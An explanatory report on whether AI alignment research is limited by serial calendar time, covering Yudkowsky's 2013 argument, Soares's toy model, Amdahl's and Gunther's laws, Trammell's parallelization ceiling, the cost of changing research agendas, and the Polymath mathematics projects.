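# Serial research time in AI alignment, and what frequent changes of agenda cost

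## What serial research time is and where the argument comes from

Serial research time is the calendar time available for research steps that people must take one after another. Pregnancy is a familiar example of a process that adding more people does not shorten. Some AI alignment researchers argue that part of their field's work consists of such steps, so calendar time, rather than staff or money, limits how fast that part can go. If they are right, a researcher who drops one line of work and starts another from scratch uses up time that no funder can replace.

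Adding people to a field raises its total output, but it doesn't speed up a result that requires a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. A field that grows tenfold may publish ten times as many papers and still reach that result no sooner.

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and the researchers in this debate worry most about future systems that will outdo people at most cognitive work. A research agenda is a line of work that spans several projects and has its own central question, concepts and methods. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models, contains several agendas. So does agent foundations, theoretical research on what agency, goals and reasoning are. A pivot means leaving one agenda for another before finishing the first or finding that it fails.

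A researcher-year is one person working for one year. Ten people working for one year provide ten researcher-years but only one year of serial time, while one person working for ten years provides ten researcher-years and ten years of serial time. Work is parallelizable if it can be split among people or machines so that adding more of them finishes it sooner. Funders can speed up such work just by paying for more researcher-years.

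### Yudkowsky's question about economic growth

The argument goes back to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a June 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that worked on the theory of safe AI. In the post, he asked whether a good person should welcome faster economic growth. "FAI" is short for Friendly AI, a very powerful AI built to be good for people. Unfriendly AI is a very powerful AI without that safeguard. Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between the two. He thought Friendly AI would most likely lose because of the "total serial research depth" of finding a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without its goals drifting.

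Economic growth matters to the argument because it puts more money and people into work on both unfriendly and Friendly AI. Yudkowsky expected the builders of unfriendly AI to use the extra people well, since they could cobble a system together out of many pieces. Work on Friendly AI looked to him "mathier and more insight-based", with each insight depending on the one before. He therefore thought faster growth would bring unfriendly AI forward more than Friendly AI, and wrote that he would rather have a default arrival date of 2055 than 2035. He was asking whether the effect of growth was good or bad, and did not propose that anyone campaign for recessions.

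Growth can matter even if it speeds everything up in proportion, which would seem to leave the order of finish unchanged. The computer engineer Wei Dai showed why with some numbers he posted under the article. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into the former and 1 into the latter. With no growth, the dangerous system arrives after 100 years, by which time the safety researchers have done 100 units. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35 years, and the safety researchers have still done 100 units. Dai's own worry was that 35 years leave fewer chances for some event to change the ratio between the two efforts. The example also isolates serial time, because the safety researchers do the same amount of work in both cases, so the difference in years matters for the research itself only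 if certain steps need calendar time as well as labour.

Paul Christiano, who later became a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was unconvinced. In the comments he broke the argument into five claims:

1. The value of the future depends mostly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has begun.
3. The outcome turns mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
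4. The main obstacle to that theory, as compared with work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
5. A 1 per cent boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant work is.

Christiano saw no way to defend a probability above 50 per cent for any of these, and he put the probability of all five together below 1 per cent.

Yudkowsky answered that a critic can make almost any event, including a moon landing, look improbable by unpacking it into a long list of supposedly necessary steps. He treated the third and fourth claims as one. He said he needed only that Friendly AI contains problems that depend heavily on insight and are harder to divide among people than work on the wide range of makeshift designs that might produce unfriendly AI. He gave this odds of 2:1 to 4:1, or roughly 67 to 80 per cent, compared with 5:1 or 10:1 for the first claim, and called it the main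 weak point of his case. He had no data behind the figures. His reason was that the opposite view, that safety work divides better than other AI work, seemed even weaker. That is a fair reason to favour his view, but it does little to support the specific odds he gave.

In giving these odds, Yudkowsky was comparing alignment with AI research in general, because growth speeds up both. Someone deciding whether to drop an agenda faces an easier question. They can take the arrival date of powerful AI as given and need to know only whether the agenda itself contains steps that must be done in sequence. It could contain such steps even if AI research in general were just as sequential.

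One of Christiano's objections also applies to claims about lost years. He imagined a million extra knowledge workers who arrive this year and leave the next, and doubted that they would make the relevant work more parallel unless much of it was already under way. Likewise, a year of serial time has value only if somebody was using it for relevant steps.

Yudkowsky's 2013 post remained the reference for the idea. In *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020), a forum reader asked for an article describing it and received a passage from the post and a pointer to a podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim.

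The researcher Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky, accepting his assumptions but arguing that growth has the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have had to divide among themselves. Self-driving cars and better coffee lids, for example, save researchers hours, so each researcher in effect works for longer before a successor takes over and starts again in ignorance. On this view, growth is like slowing time down, and it most helps projects that suit a few people working for a long time.

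A serial problem fixes the number and order of its steps, but Grace's point is that the calendar time depends on how fast one person can take them. A researcher who goes from eight working hours a day to nine can finish a nine-year chain in eight years, if each step takes a fixed number of hours of attention. Grace said her reply would fail if growth sped up much of life without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare. She found that "not obviously true", but Yudkowsky's argument more or less requires it. Neither had evidence on the point, and the coffee lid example is very different from inventing a new mathematical framework. Grace's remark about successors also applies to a pivot within one career, because the same person becomes a beginner again.

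### Two ways to lose serial time

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the idea in 2022 in the form that alignment researchers now usually cite. He left out economic growth and divided alignment labour into two kinds, one that many people can share and one that needs a long run of years. He argued that the second is the bottleneck, and illustrated this with a toy model that used made-up numbers. He was answering a common defence among researchers whose work makes AI more capable, that it helps alignment even more and so does good on balance. Soares replied that their work used up serial time in exchange for more of the shareable labour, which was never in short supply.

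Researchers can lose serial time in two ways. If powerful AI arrives sooner, everyone working on a long chain of steps has fewer years left, whether or not they had any part in the speed-up. A researcher can also lose serial time with the deadline unchanged, by abandoning one line of work and starting another from its first step. Suppose the deadline is ten years off and an agenda needs eight years of consecutive steps. Moving the deadline three years closer leaves seven, which is too few. Working for three years and then switching to a different eight-year agenda also leaves seven, if nothing from the old work helps with the new.

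The two losses need different remedies because no single researcher sets the deadline, while a pivot is usually the decision of the researcher or their employer. A pivot can also be only a partial loss, since people keep some of what they have learned, and it harms one agenda, whereas a nearer deadline harms all of them.

The dispute over the deadline has run for years, and the researchers who sped AI up had reasons. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts in his critical history *What just happened?* how Dario Amodei led the scaling-up of OpenAI's early language models and justified it largely by saying that alignment research would benefit from stronger systems. Christiano, who also worked at OpenAI, argued that heavier investment early on would use up the easy gains and so slow progress later, though he allowed for "some dependence on serial time". If some steps in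 AI progress must wait for others, taking some of them early brings the deadline forward, and the later slowdown may not make up for it. Ngo thinks a simpler model is right, in which doing things earlier lets people do more later. He does not say that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to work that out reliably.

The rest of this report is about pivots. The argument against them combines Soares's premise that some alignment work needs long, unbroken stretches of calendar time with the observation that researchers switch agendas when they come to feel the deadline is near. Together, these imply that researchers respond to a shortage of time by wasting some of what they have. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument. Soares did not make it in 2022, when he was writing about work that speeds up AI.

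*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) begins with the pressure to switch agendas. Short timelines, the expectation that AI able to match people at most cognitive work will arrive within a few years, seem to leave some kinds of research too little time to produce results. One commenter spelled out the usual inference, that anyone who expects powerful AI soon should move to work that gives results quickly, such as methods for keeping AI systems under control. Another put the fall in usefulness of long-horizon work at "probably a factor of 10", since every hour on deep theory is an hour taken from safety work on existing systems or from policy. Nesov wants people to continue the slow agendas, but his reason is that they can be handed over to AIs that do research, not that restarting sets the work back. The exchange is good evidence that people feel pressure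 to switch and argue for doing so, though it does not show how many.

Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, starts from the same shortage but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Kidd, who helps run a training programme for alignment researchers, feared that there "might not be enough serial time with the teams we have", and he wanted the field to run more agendas side by side, chosen so that they would not all fail for the same reason. More teams do not shorten any one chain, but they give the field more chances that one of the chains turns out to be short. This is a reasonable bet, and it is compatible with the case against pivots, because it adds teams to new agendas without pulling any off old ones.

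There is also a competing explanation for why researchers change agendas. In the preceding essay of his history, Ngo says that most alignment research no longer aims at new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently does. He attributes this largely to money and prestige. By his figures, the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Researchers who followed the grants may not have felt hurried. A pivot loses the same research time under either explanation, but telling researchers to stay calm as the deadline approaches will not help much if they are moving because of funding.

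### What has to be true

The argument depends on three premises. The first is that some of the work alignment needs is serial. If enough researchers working in parallel could reach every necessary result quickly, a wasted year would cost only money. Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on their own judgement to defend this premise, and Soares adds examples from the history of mathematics and physics, but neither has measured it in alignment research.

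The argument also assumes that a pivot loses much of the serial progress already made. Researchers keep some of their concepts, tools, skills and written results, and could keep most of them, particularly when they move to a neighbouring agenda. If a colleague who understands the work carries on with it, the old agenda has one fewer researcher, but its serial progress continues. The field loses serial time when the last person who could take the next step leaves.

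The argument also requires that the lost work would have mattered. Some agendas would have produced nothing useful, and others needed more years than anyone had, so leaving them early did little harm or even helped. This is the hardest of the three conditions to check, because the people who leave an agenda are usually the ones who had the best chance of finding out what it would have produced.

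## How a sequential step sets a minimum time

Two things limit how fast a project can finish: the total work, which takes less time when more people share it, and the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The project takes at least as long as the total work divided by the number of people, or the length of the longest chain, whichever is larger.

### Soares's numbers

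In Soares's 2022 toy model, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. The work within a chunk has to be done in order, so each chunk takes at least 25 years.

He suggested staffing the 900 researcher-years with either 180 people for five years or, more realistically in his view, 1,800 people for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The second option uses 18,000 researcher-years to get 900 useful ones, but in the model this waste only costs money, because money can buy more of this labour.

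The four chunks puzzled some of his readers. One was "quite confused" by them, and another restated the idea as three parts that must be done in order, each taking at least five years, for a minimum of fifteen. That is a valid example of a chain, but Soares's chunks can be worked on at the same time. Four people or teams can start together and finish 25 years later, so the minimum is 25 years. If the chunks had to be done in order, they would take 100 years, which contradicts his treating 26 years as enough.

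Forty people can finish all the work in 25 years. Four of them each take one of the 25-year chunks, and the other 36 each complete five of the five-year pieces. Twenty people would need 50 years, because the work totals 1,000 researcher-years. Adding people speeds up the work until there are forty, but four hundred would still need 25 years because each chunk takes that long.

Soares next supposes that powerful AI is 26 years away and that somebody's research brings it two years closer. With 24 years left, the field can complete all 900 parallelizable years of work, but each of the four chunks will still be a year short of completion, which is fatal in the model.

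### Which assumption carries the result

The serial share, 100 years out of 1,000, has little to do with the outcome. In the table, the total stays at 1,000 researcher-years, there are as many staff as the work can use, and only the way the serial part divides changes.

| Serial work | Serial share | Minimum time | With 26 years left | With 24 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four chunks of 25 years, side by side | 10% | 25 years | Finished | Not finished |
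| One chunk of 25 years | 2.5% | 25 years | Finished | Not finished |
| Twenty chunks of 5 years, side by side | 10% | 5 years | Finished | Finished |
| Four chunks of 25 years, end to end | 10% | 100 years | Not finished | Not finished |

The longest chain of serial work sets the minimum time. If that chain is a single 25-year chunk, cutting the serial share of the work to a quarter of its size does not shorten the minimum as long as the chunk remains. Breaking the serial work into short, independent chunks removes the danger of running out of time, even if the serial share stays at 10 per cent.

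The choice of deadline matters almost as much. Soares put it one year beyond the end of the chain, where a loss of two years does the most damage. If powerful AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the field would fail with or without the loss. Nobody knows the date, so a fairer version treats it as equally likely to fall at any point from 10 to 50 years from now. A two-year loss then turns success into failure only if the original date lay between 25 and 27 years away, a chance of 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. That is a large risk for one research programme to impose on everybody, though far from certain failure.

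One commenter asked whether Soares had a similar model for building powerful AI. If that project also has a longest chain of sequential steps, then people who do its parallelizable work do not bring the date forward, and the two-year loss never happens. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks powerful AI needs few further serial years, if any, so that extra labour of almost any sort speeds it up. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on safety work needing more serial time than other AI work, a difference Yudkowsky had put odds on in 2013.

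Soares's figure of 25 years reflects his view that a field often can't replace a half-right framework until a new generation of researchers has been trained in it. He thought alignment might need several such rounds, so 25 years felt "pretty fast" to him. He also said his real picture of the research was more complicated than the model.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know a version of this limit as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Let p be the share of a program's running time that several processors can divide among themselves, and N the number of processors. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the divisible share shrinks to p/N:

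speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.9, ten processors need 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, which makes the program about 5.3 times as fast. A hundred processors make it 9.2 times as fast and a thousand 9.9 times. The speedup can't exceed ten times, because the serial tenth of the program takes the same time however many processors there are. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a blog post, applies the formula to science. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast.

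Amdahl's formula overstates the minimum time in Soares's model, where nine-tenths of the work is also parallelizable. One researcher alone would need 1,000 years, so a maximum speed-up of ten gives a minimum of 100 years, but the true minimum in his model is 25. The formula treats the serial tenth as a single chain, whereas Soares has four chains side by side. It also assumes that every other processor stands idle while the serial part runs, but researchers do not have to wait like that. Under Amdahl's law, forty workers would take about 122 years to do a job that Soares's forty researchers finish in 25. So knowing what percentage of alignment work is serial is not enough to calculate a minimum time.

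The law also covers only how much sooner extra workers can finish a fixed job. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, distinguish this from how much more work they can do in a fixed time. By the fixed-time measure, ten processors that spend a tenth of the run on serial work do 9.1 times as much as one processor would in the same period, while they finish a fixed job 5.3 times as fast.

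Both measures are generous to large groups, because they leave out the cost of keeping people informed about each other's work. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for it. In his formula, as *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives it, the capacity of N workers is

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

where σ is the serial share and κ the cost that each pair of workers imposes by getting in each other's way. With κ at zero this is Amdahl's law again. If σ is 0.1 and κ is just 0.001, capacity peaks at 30 workers, who achieve 6.3 times what one does. A hundred workers achieve 4.8 times, so the last seventy have slowed the project down.

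### Where research differs from a program

A programmer can read the code to see which operations must wait for others, but researchers on an open problem cannot, because much of their work is finding out what the next step is.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) builds this into a simulation of groups of AI agents. It represents a task as a network of steps, each of which becomes available only when all its prerequisites are complete. The agents don't know the network in advance, so a coordinator can assign a new agent only to steps that are already available. Extra agents don't help when few steps are open, even if hundreds will open later. Chai can compute the best group size because his program generates the network, but for a real research problem, people can draw the network only afterwards.

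Results can also add or remove steps. If an agenda appears to need five sequential steps of five years each, fifteen years remain after the first ten. A result showing that the fourth step is unnecessary would cut that to ten years, while discovering that the framework behind the third step is wrong, and that someone must first invent a better one, would raise it to twenty. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build human-level AI, makes the related point that big research programmes always hit unforeseen obstacles. According to the paper, money helps most when there are several possible ways round an obstacle and separate teams can try them at once, and least when one sub-problem has to wait for another.

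For this reason, the figure of 25 years is best read as a guess about an average. The same reason weakens the advice to put serial work first. One of Soares's commenters objected that this advice assumes people can tell in advance which work must be done in sequence, when they may learn that from parallelizable research. A hundred people running routine experiments might find a fact that makes a decade of theory unnecessary. They might equally find no such fact, and a field that had relied on them could not recover the decade it could have spent on theory.

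### How growth economists treat the limit

How research speed depends on the number of researchers matters to economists who study long-run growth, because in their models new ideas make economies grow. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) writes the growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It found that research effort had risen substantially across many industries while research productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

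That decline happens over time, as the easier ideas run out. Progress is also lost at any one moment when researchers duplicate each other's work. Growth models usually represent this loss with an exponent. If the number of researchers is R, the speed of progress is proportional to R to the power λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers work twice as fast, and a hundred times as many work ten times as fast. Each additional researcher helps less than the last, but the formula puts no upper limit on speed. Ten thousand times as many researchers would work a hundred times as fast, and under the formula, enough of them could make a century of progress in less than a week.

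Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its own productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, and probably repeat the process several times. With today's tools, he writes, "no headcount can eliminate the time needed for these sequential steps."

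Trammell criticizes models of what happens once AI does AI research. His forum post *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists several studies, including some of his own, that follow the standard approach. A prominent example is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues from past data that AI systems improving AI systems could overcome diminishing returns.

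Not every model in this literature lacks a ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supposes that AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. With human labour L and unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, which here has nothing to do with Gunther's, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If α is 0.9 and tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), the limit is 10L, the same tenfold cap as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 it is 100L. This ceiling comes from a shortage of people, though, and hiring twice as many doubles it. Hiring does nothing for a chain of steps, so a cap of this kind can't stand in for serial time.

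### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell's remedy is to add what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the raw effort and the amount this technology can absorb. His factory would absorb more engineers if it had an accurate simulator of the production line, because they could test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents plays the same role in AI research.

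The ceiling can therefore rise, and its speed determines what happens after AI takes over research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, progress accelerates without limit, as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. In the remaining case, parallelization technology improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, and automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

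A made-up example shows why past data cannot settle which case holds. Suppose the ceiling on useful research effort starts at sixteen times today's effort and doubles every two years, while effort doubles every year. For eight years the ceiling has no effect, so the data from that period would show no trace of it. Four years later, three-quarters of the effort is wasted.

Trammell himself thinks that a lack of research effort has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work among researchers. Taken at face value, this counts against Soares's view, because it implies that a field of ordinary size would still go faster with more people. Both can be right, because Trammell is describing technology as a whole and Soares a handful of theoretical problems that few people work on. But someone who believes that adding people would no longer speed up alignment research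 is claiming that the field is unusual, and needs a reason specific to alignment.

Trammell names two sources of the limit in AI research. The first is what he calls the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only something like faster chips shortens each run. The second is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid duplicate plans, learn from one another, spread out over promising directions and combine their results. Better organisation can ease this problem, and Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. Soares's 25-year chunks fit neither description well. As with serial depth, each step needs the last, but the steps are concepts in somebody's head, and faster chips can't speed those up for human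 researchers.

### What nobody has measured

Trammell writes that how fast the ceiling rises is an important empirical question that "has barely been studied." He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and measuring how progress changes with group size. His example is making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, where anyone can score an attempt. The fixed period matters because the remaining improvements get harder to find over a long project, and that would look like a failure to work in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far money can raise the ceiling.

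His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds a method that uses the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT's training and needs no new experiment. Suppose improvement A came first and B a month later. If B works just as well with A removed, two teams could have found them in the same week. If B does nothing without A, researchers probably had to find A first. Checking the whole history this way would give an estimate of its longest chain of dependent improvements.

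Teams have since run experiments close to the one Trammell wanted, and their results vary. At one end, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports no gain from four agents working in parallel on a model-training task. At the other, *Agensh* (2026) reports a rise from 34 to 55 per cent on a software task when the number of agents increased from one to 1,024. All of these tasks were scored automatically.

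Both methods are harder to apply to alignment than to NanoGPT. The serial work Soares describes is finding the right concepts, and no program can score whether a group of agents or people has found one. The historical method looks more promising, since someone could check which results in a line of alignment papers would have been possible without the earlier ones. But it would cover only the steps researchers have already taken, and the argument about serial time concerns the steps that remain.

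Any figure for the serial share of alignment work is therefore a judgement. That includes the claim that the share is zero, and so enough funding could make up for any lost year. It would be more useful to list the steps of a particular agenda, which steps depend on the results of others, and a range for how long each will take. Other researchers could then dispute individual steps.

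## Whether more researchers can shorten conceptual work

Soares's numerical model assumed that each serial chunk takes 25 years. In a later post he explained why he doubts that extra people could shorten one. He wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many highly skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

As evidence, Soares cited five people who each lead a line of research: Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. He thought none of them speeds up any of the others. He argued that people need an intuition to guide them through a problem like this. Few people have a promising one, and there are so many directions to take that two people who do will rarely have the same one. He guessed that operations staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might still make a leader about twice as fast.

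He had also tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed each time. He didn't describe the attempts, and he acknowledged that someone else might succeed. So the claim rests on one manager's experience and his impression of a handful of colleagues.

Soares offered what he called a "crappy toy model" in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join in. He added that real paths differ in length, so newcomers bring the date forward at least a little.

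### Many paths at once

How much newcomers help depends on how much the time to success varies from path to path. One commenter replaced the fixed 30 years with a constant chance of success each year, set so that a single leader takes 30 years on average. If n leaders work separately, the first success then takes 30/n years on average, the same as if they had divided one 30-year project perfectly among themselves.

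That model has no minimum time, since somebody could succeed in the first week. A compromise is to assume that every path takes at least ten years, followed by a wait averaging another twenty.

| Leaders on separate paths | Every path takes 30 years | Constant yearly chance, average 30 years | At least 10 years, average 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
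| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

In the third column, a hundred leaders finish in under four months, which is hard to believe for a problem that needs new concepts. In the last column, the first few leaders help a great deal, but the next ninety save less than two years.

In the constant-chance model, the chance of success is the same every year, so a leader who has worked for ten years is no closer to the answer than one who has just started. That leader loses nothing by moving to an equally promising agenda. If the work takes at least ten years, however, a leader who moves to an unrelated agenda after three years loses those three years. Anyone who thinks that pivots set research back therefore has to reject the constant-chance model, in which parallel search fully replaces calendar time.

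All three columns assume that every approach would eventually work. Another commenter thought it more likely that most approaches fail and that nobody knows which until someone has checked. If each approach has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40 per cent with ten approaches and 92 per cent with fifty.

The calculation assumes that approaches fail independently. Fifty approaches that share a mistaken picture of future AI would fail together, so Kidd wanted agendas that would fail in different ways. Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers that all think alike, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

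Another reply concerns the quality of the best result rather than its timing. One commenter simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are far better than the rest, and found that the expected best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. That holds only for very heavy tails. If the chance of a result better than x falls off as 1/x^α, the expected best of n tries grows as n^(1/α) for α above 1. At α = 1.1, a hundred times as many tries give a best result about 66 times as good. At α = 2 it is ten times as good, and for a bell curve the gain is far smaller. Nobody knows which distribution fits alignment research. The commenter conceded that Soares's point still holds if every attempt needs some minimum time before it can succeed.

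Adding researchers to a parallel search also stops helping once they crowd each other. A reader from another field compared researchers to programs searching a landscape for its lowest point. More programs cover the ground faster, up to a limit, and each has to run for a while before its findings mean anything. This reader guessed that alignment is far from crowded, because in a crowded field even very productive people keep finding that somebody has already had their idea. The forum post *PSA* supports this guess by claiming that little safety work is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI.

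Kidd agreed with Soares that people who can lead are scarce, and concluded that the field should produce more of them. His 2023 memo gives some evidence of the scarcity. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. MIRI had long frozen hiring, but hired five people at once when a researcher called Vivek joined. Kidd thought engineers were comparatively easy to train, through courses that others could copy, while leads needed close mentoring and a group of peers. He called contributors a serial bottleneck, meaning that they affect how fast one agenda moves, and leads a parallel bottleneck, meaning that they affect how many agendas can run.

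### Culture, matching and management

Soares thought it was healthy that researchers in a young field don't "stack", or build on each other's work. Some of his readers suspected that alignment researchers could stack better than they do. *Yes, the non-stacking issue in the alignment community*, a reply to his post, attributes the problem mostly to the subject matter but also to the culture of LessWrong, where inventing one's own formalism is more fun and earns more approval from readers than extending someone else's. Academic journals discourage this, because a paper that reinvents a known concept is hard to publish. The reply gives the example of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work on predictive systems might have saved the field several years if people had built on it.

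That plausibly explains duplicated effort. It explains less well why Yudkowsky and Christiano don't speed each other up, since they disagree about what the problem is, and a stricter journal editor would not settle that disagreement.

Another commenter, drawing on experience in academia, estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers share a view of a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. The estimate is rough, but it makes Soares's failures unsurprising. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so even at the better odds there is only about a one in five chance that any of them is a good match. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, about 5 to 25 of which should be good matches. If the estimate is right, a larger field would contain more pairs who work well together, though they would still have to find each other.

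The same person thought that research groups undervalue good managers, who keep research-minded people on a shared task. Another reader said more bluntly that being good at mathematics is no sign of being good at coordinating people, so a researcher who tries it should expect to fail many times. This reader also rejected Soares's standard, since nobody expects a million people to build a power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people would. That objection is fair, but relaxing the standard doesn't help much, because Soares estimates that a well-supported leader could work twice as fast, and fitting a 30-year path into ten years would require working three times as fast.

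### Proposals for splitting theory work

A thread on the same forum asked how researchers might split work that looks inherently serial. Most of the suggestions would relieve the theorist of other tasks rather than divide the theory itself. Someone else could mow the theorist's lawn and cook. Experts could answer questions on call, so that a theorist who needs unfamiliar mathematics gets it explained in an hour instead of searching textbooks for a week. Assistants could collect and summarise the literature.

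These measures shorten the chain by helping the researcher work through it faster. By Amdahl's law, if chores, searching and routine learning take up half of a theorist's working time, removing all of them doubles the theorist's speed, and adding more assistants cannot increase it further. That agrees with Soares's factor of two, though neither figure comes from a measurement. Tutors are perhaps the most promising of these measures, because learning is itself a chain of steps that a good teacher can shorten.

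Another suggestion was to fund a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1 per cent would succeed. Kidd's version combines a theorist, an experimenter and a "distiller", who writes up ideas so that others can use them. If each team has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent teams have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. This is still parallel search, with each searcher somewhat faster, and a hundred teams need a hundred good managers.

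### What the history of mathematics can show

One reader of Soares's post wanted historians to list important discoveries and check whether the distinction between serial and parallel work fits them. But the historical record shows only how long a result took the people who happened to work on it, and the minimum time may have been much shorter. Evidence that rivals reached the result soon after the winner, or that nobody worked on the problem for long stretches, helps to distinguish the two.

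The broadest data come from *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), which used 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia. Mathematicians had resolved 60 of them by January 2012. The simplest model that the data did not rule out gave each conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being resolved each year, or an average wait of 100 years.

A constant 1 per cent, like the constant yearly chance in the table, means that old problems are no nearer to solution than new ones. The two researchers put little weight on it because other curves fitted about as well, the number of mathematicians had grown throughout the period, and the list probably leaves out many conjectures settled within a few decades. They concluded that they had too little data to say anything meaningful about the underlying process. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make the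 1 per cent rate an even poorer guide to the future.

The time between a conjecture and its proof also varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, including one that Daniel Quillen settled after 8 years and one that took 78. The wait can be much longer than the time spent on the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but Andrew Wiles spent about eight years proving it.

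Andrew Wiles started working on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986, when Ken Ribet showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles worked on that conjecture for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in 1993. Reviewers found a gap, which he closed in 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. This looks like Soares's lone researcher in a "mountain lair", and it shows that one person can do a long chain of work alone. But Wiles told almost nobody, so others had no chance to shorten it. The repair also relied on a method he had given up years before, so changing his approach had set him back less than it seemed to at the time.

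### The Polymath projects

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers ran something closer to an experiment. In January 2009 he asked whether a large group could solve a problem that does not naturally break into many subtasks, or whether such problems suit only one, two or three people. The physicist Michael Nielsen discusses this question in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Roughly, if the grid has enough dimensions, any set filling a fixed share of its cells contains a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof that used difficult methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. He asked people to post partial ideas on his blog instead of working in private. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological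 study of the project, notes that its organisers deliberately did not divide the problem into separate tasks.

In the Polymath project, 27 people posted about 800 substantial comments in 37 days, according to an article by Gowers and Nielsen excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). By then Gowers was confident that they had an elementary proof of the whole theorem, though he had aimed only at a special case. Prospect's *Go figure* reports that he had expected a problem of that kind to take much longer. Writing up the proof took closer to six months.

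This is good evidence against the idea that only one person at a time can work on a problem that can't be divided. It is weaker evidence about finding new concepts, because the participants knew that the theorem was true and could tell when they had proved it. The group also stayed small. Gowers had hoped that many people would make small contributions, but found that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". Nielsen added that a conversation gets harder to follow as more people join it, and guessed that the project was already near its limit. Gunther's penalty for large groups appeared here at about two dozen people.

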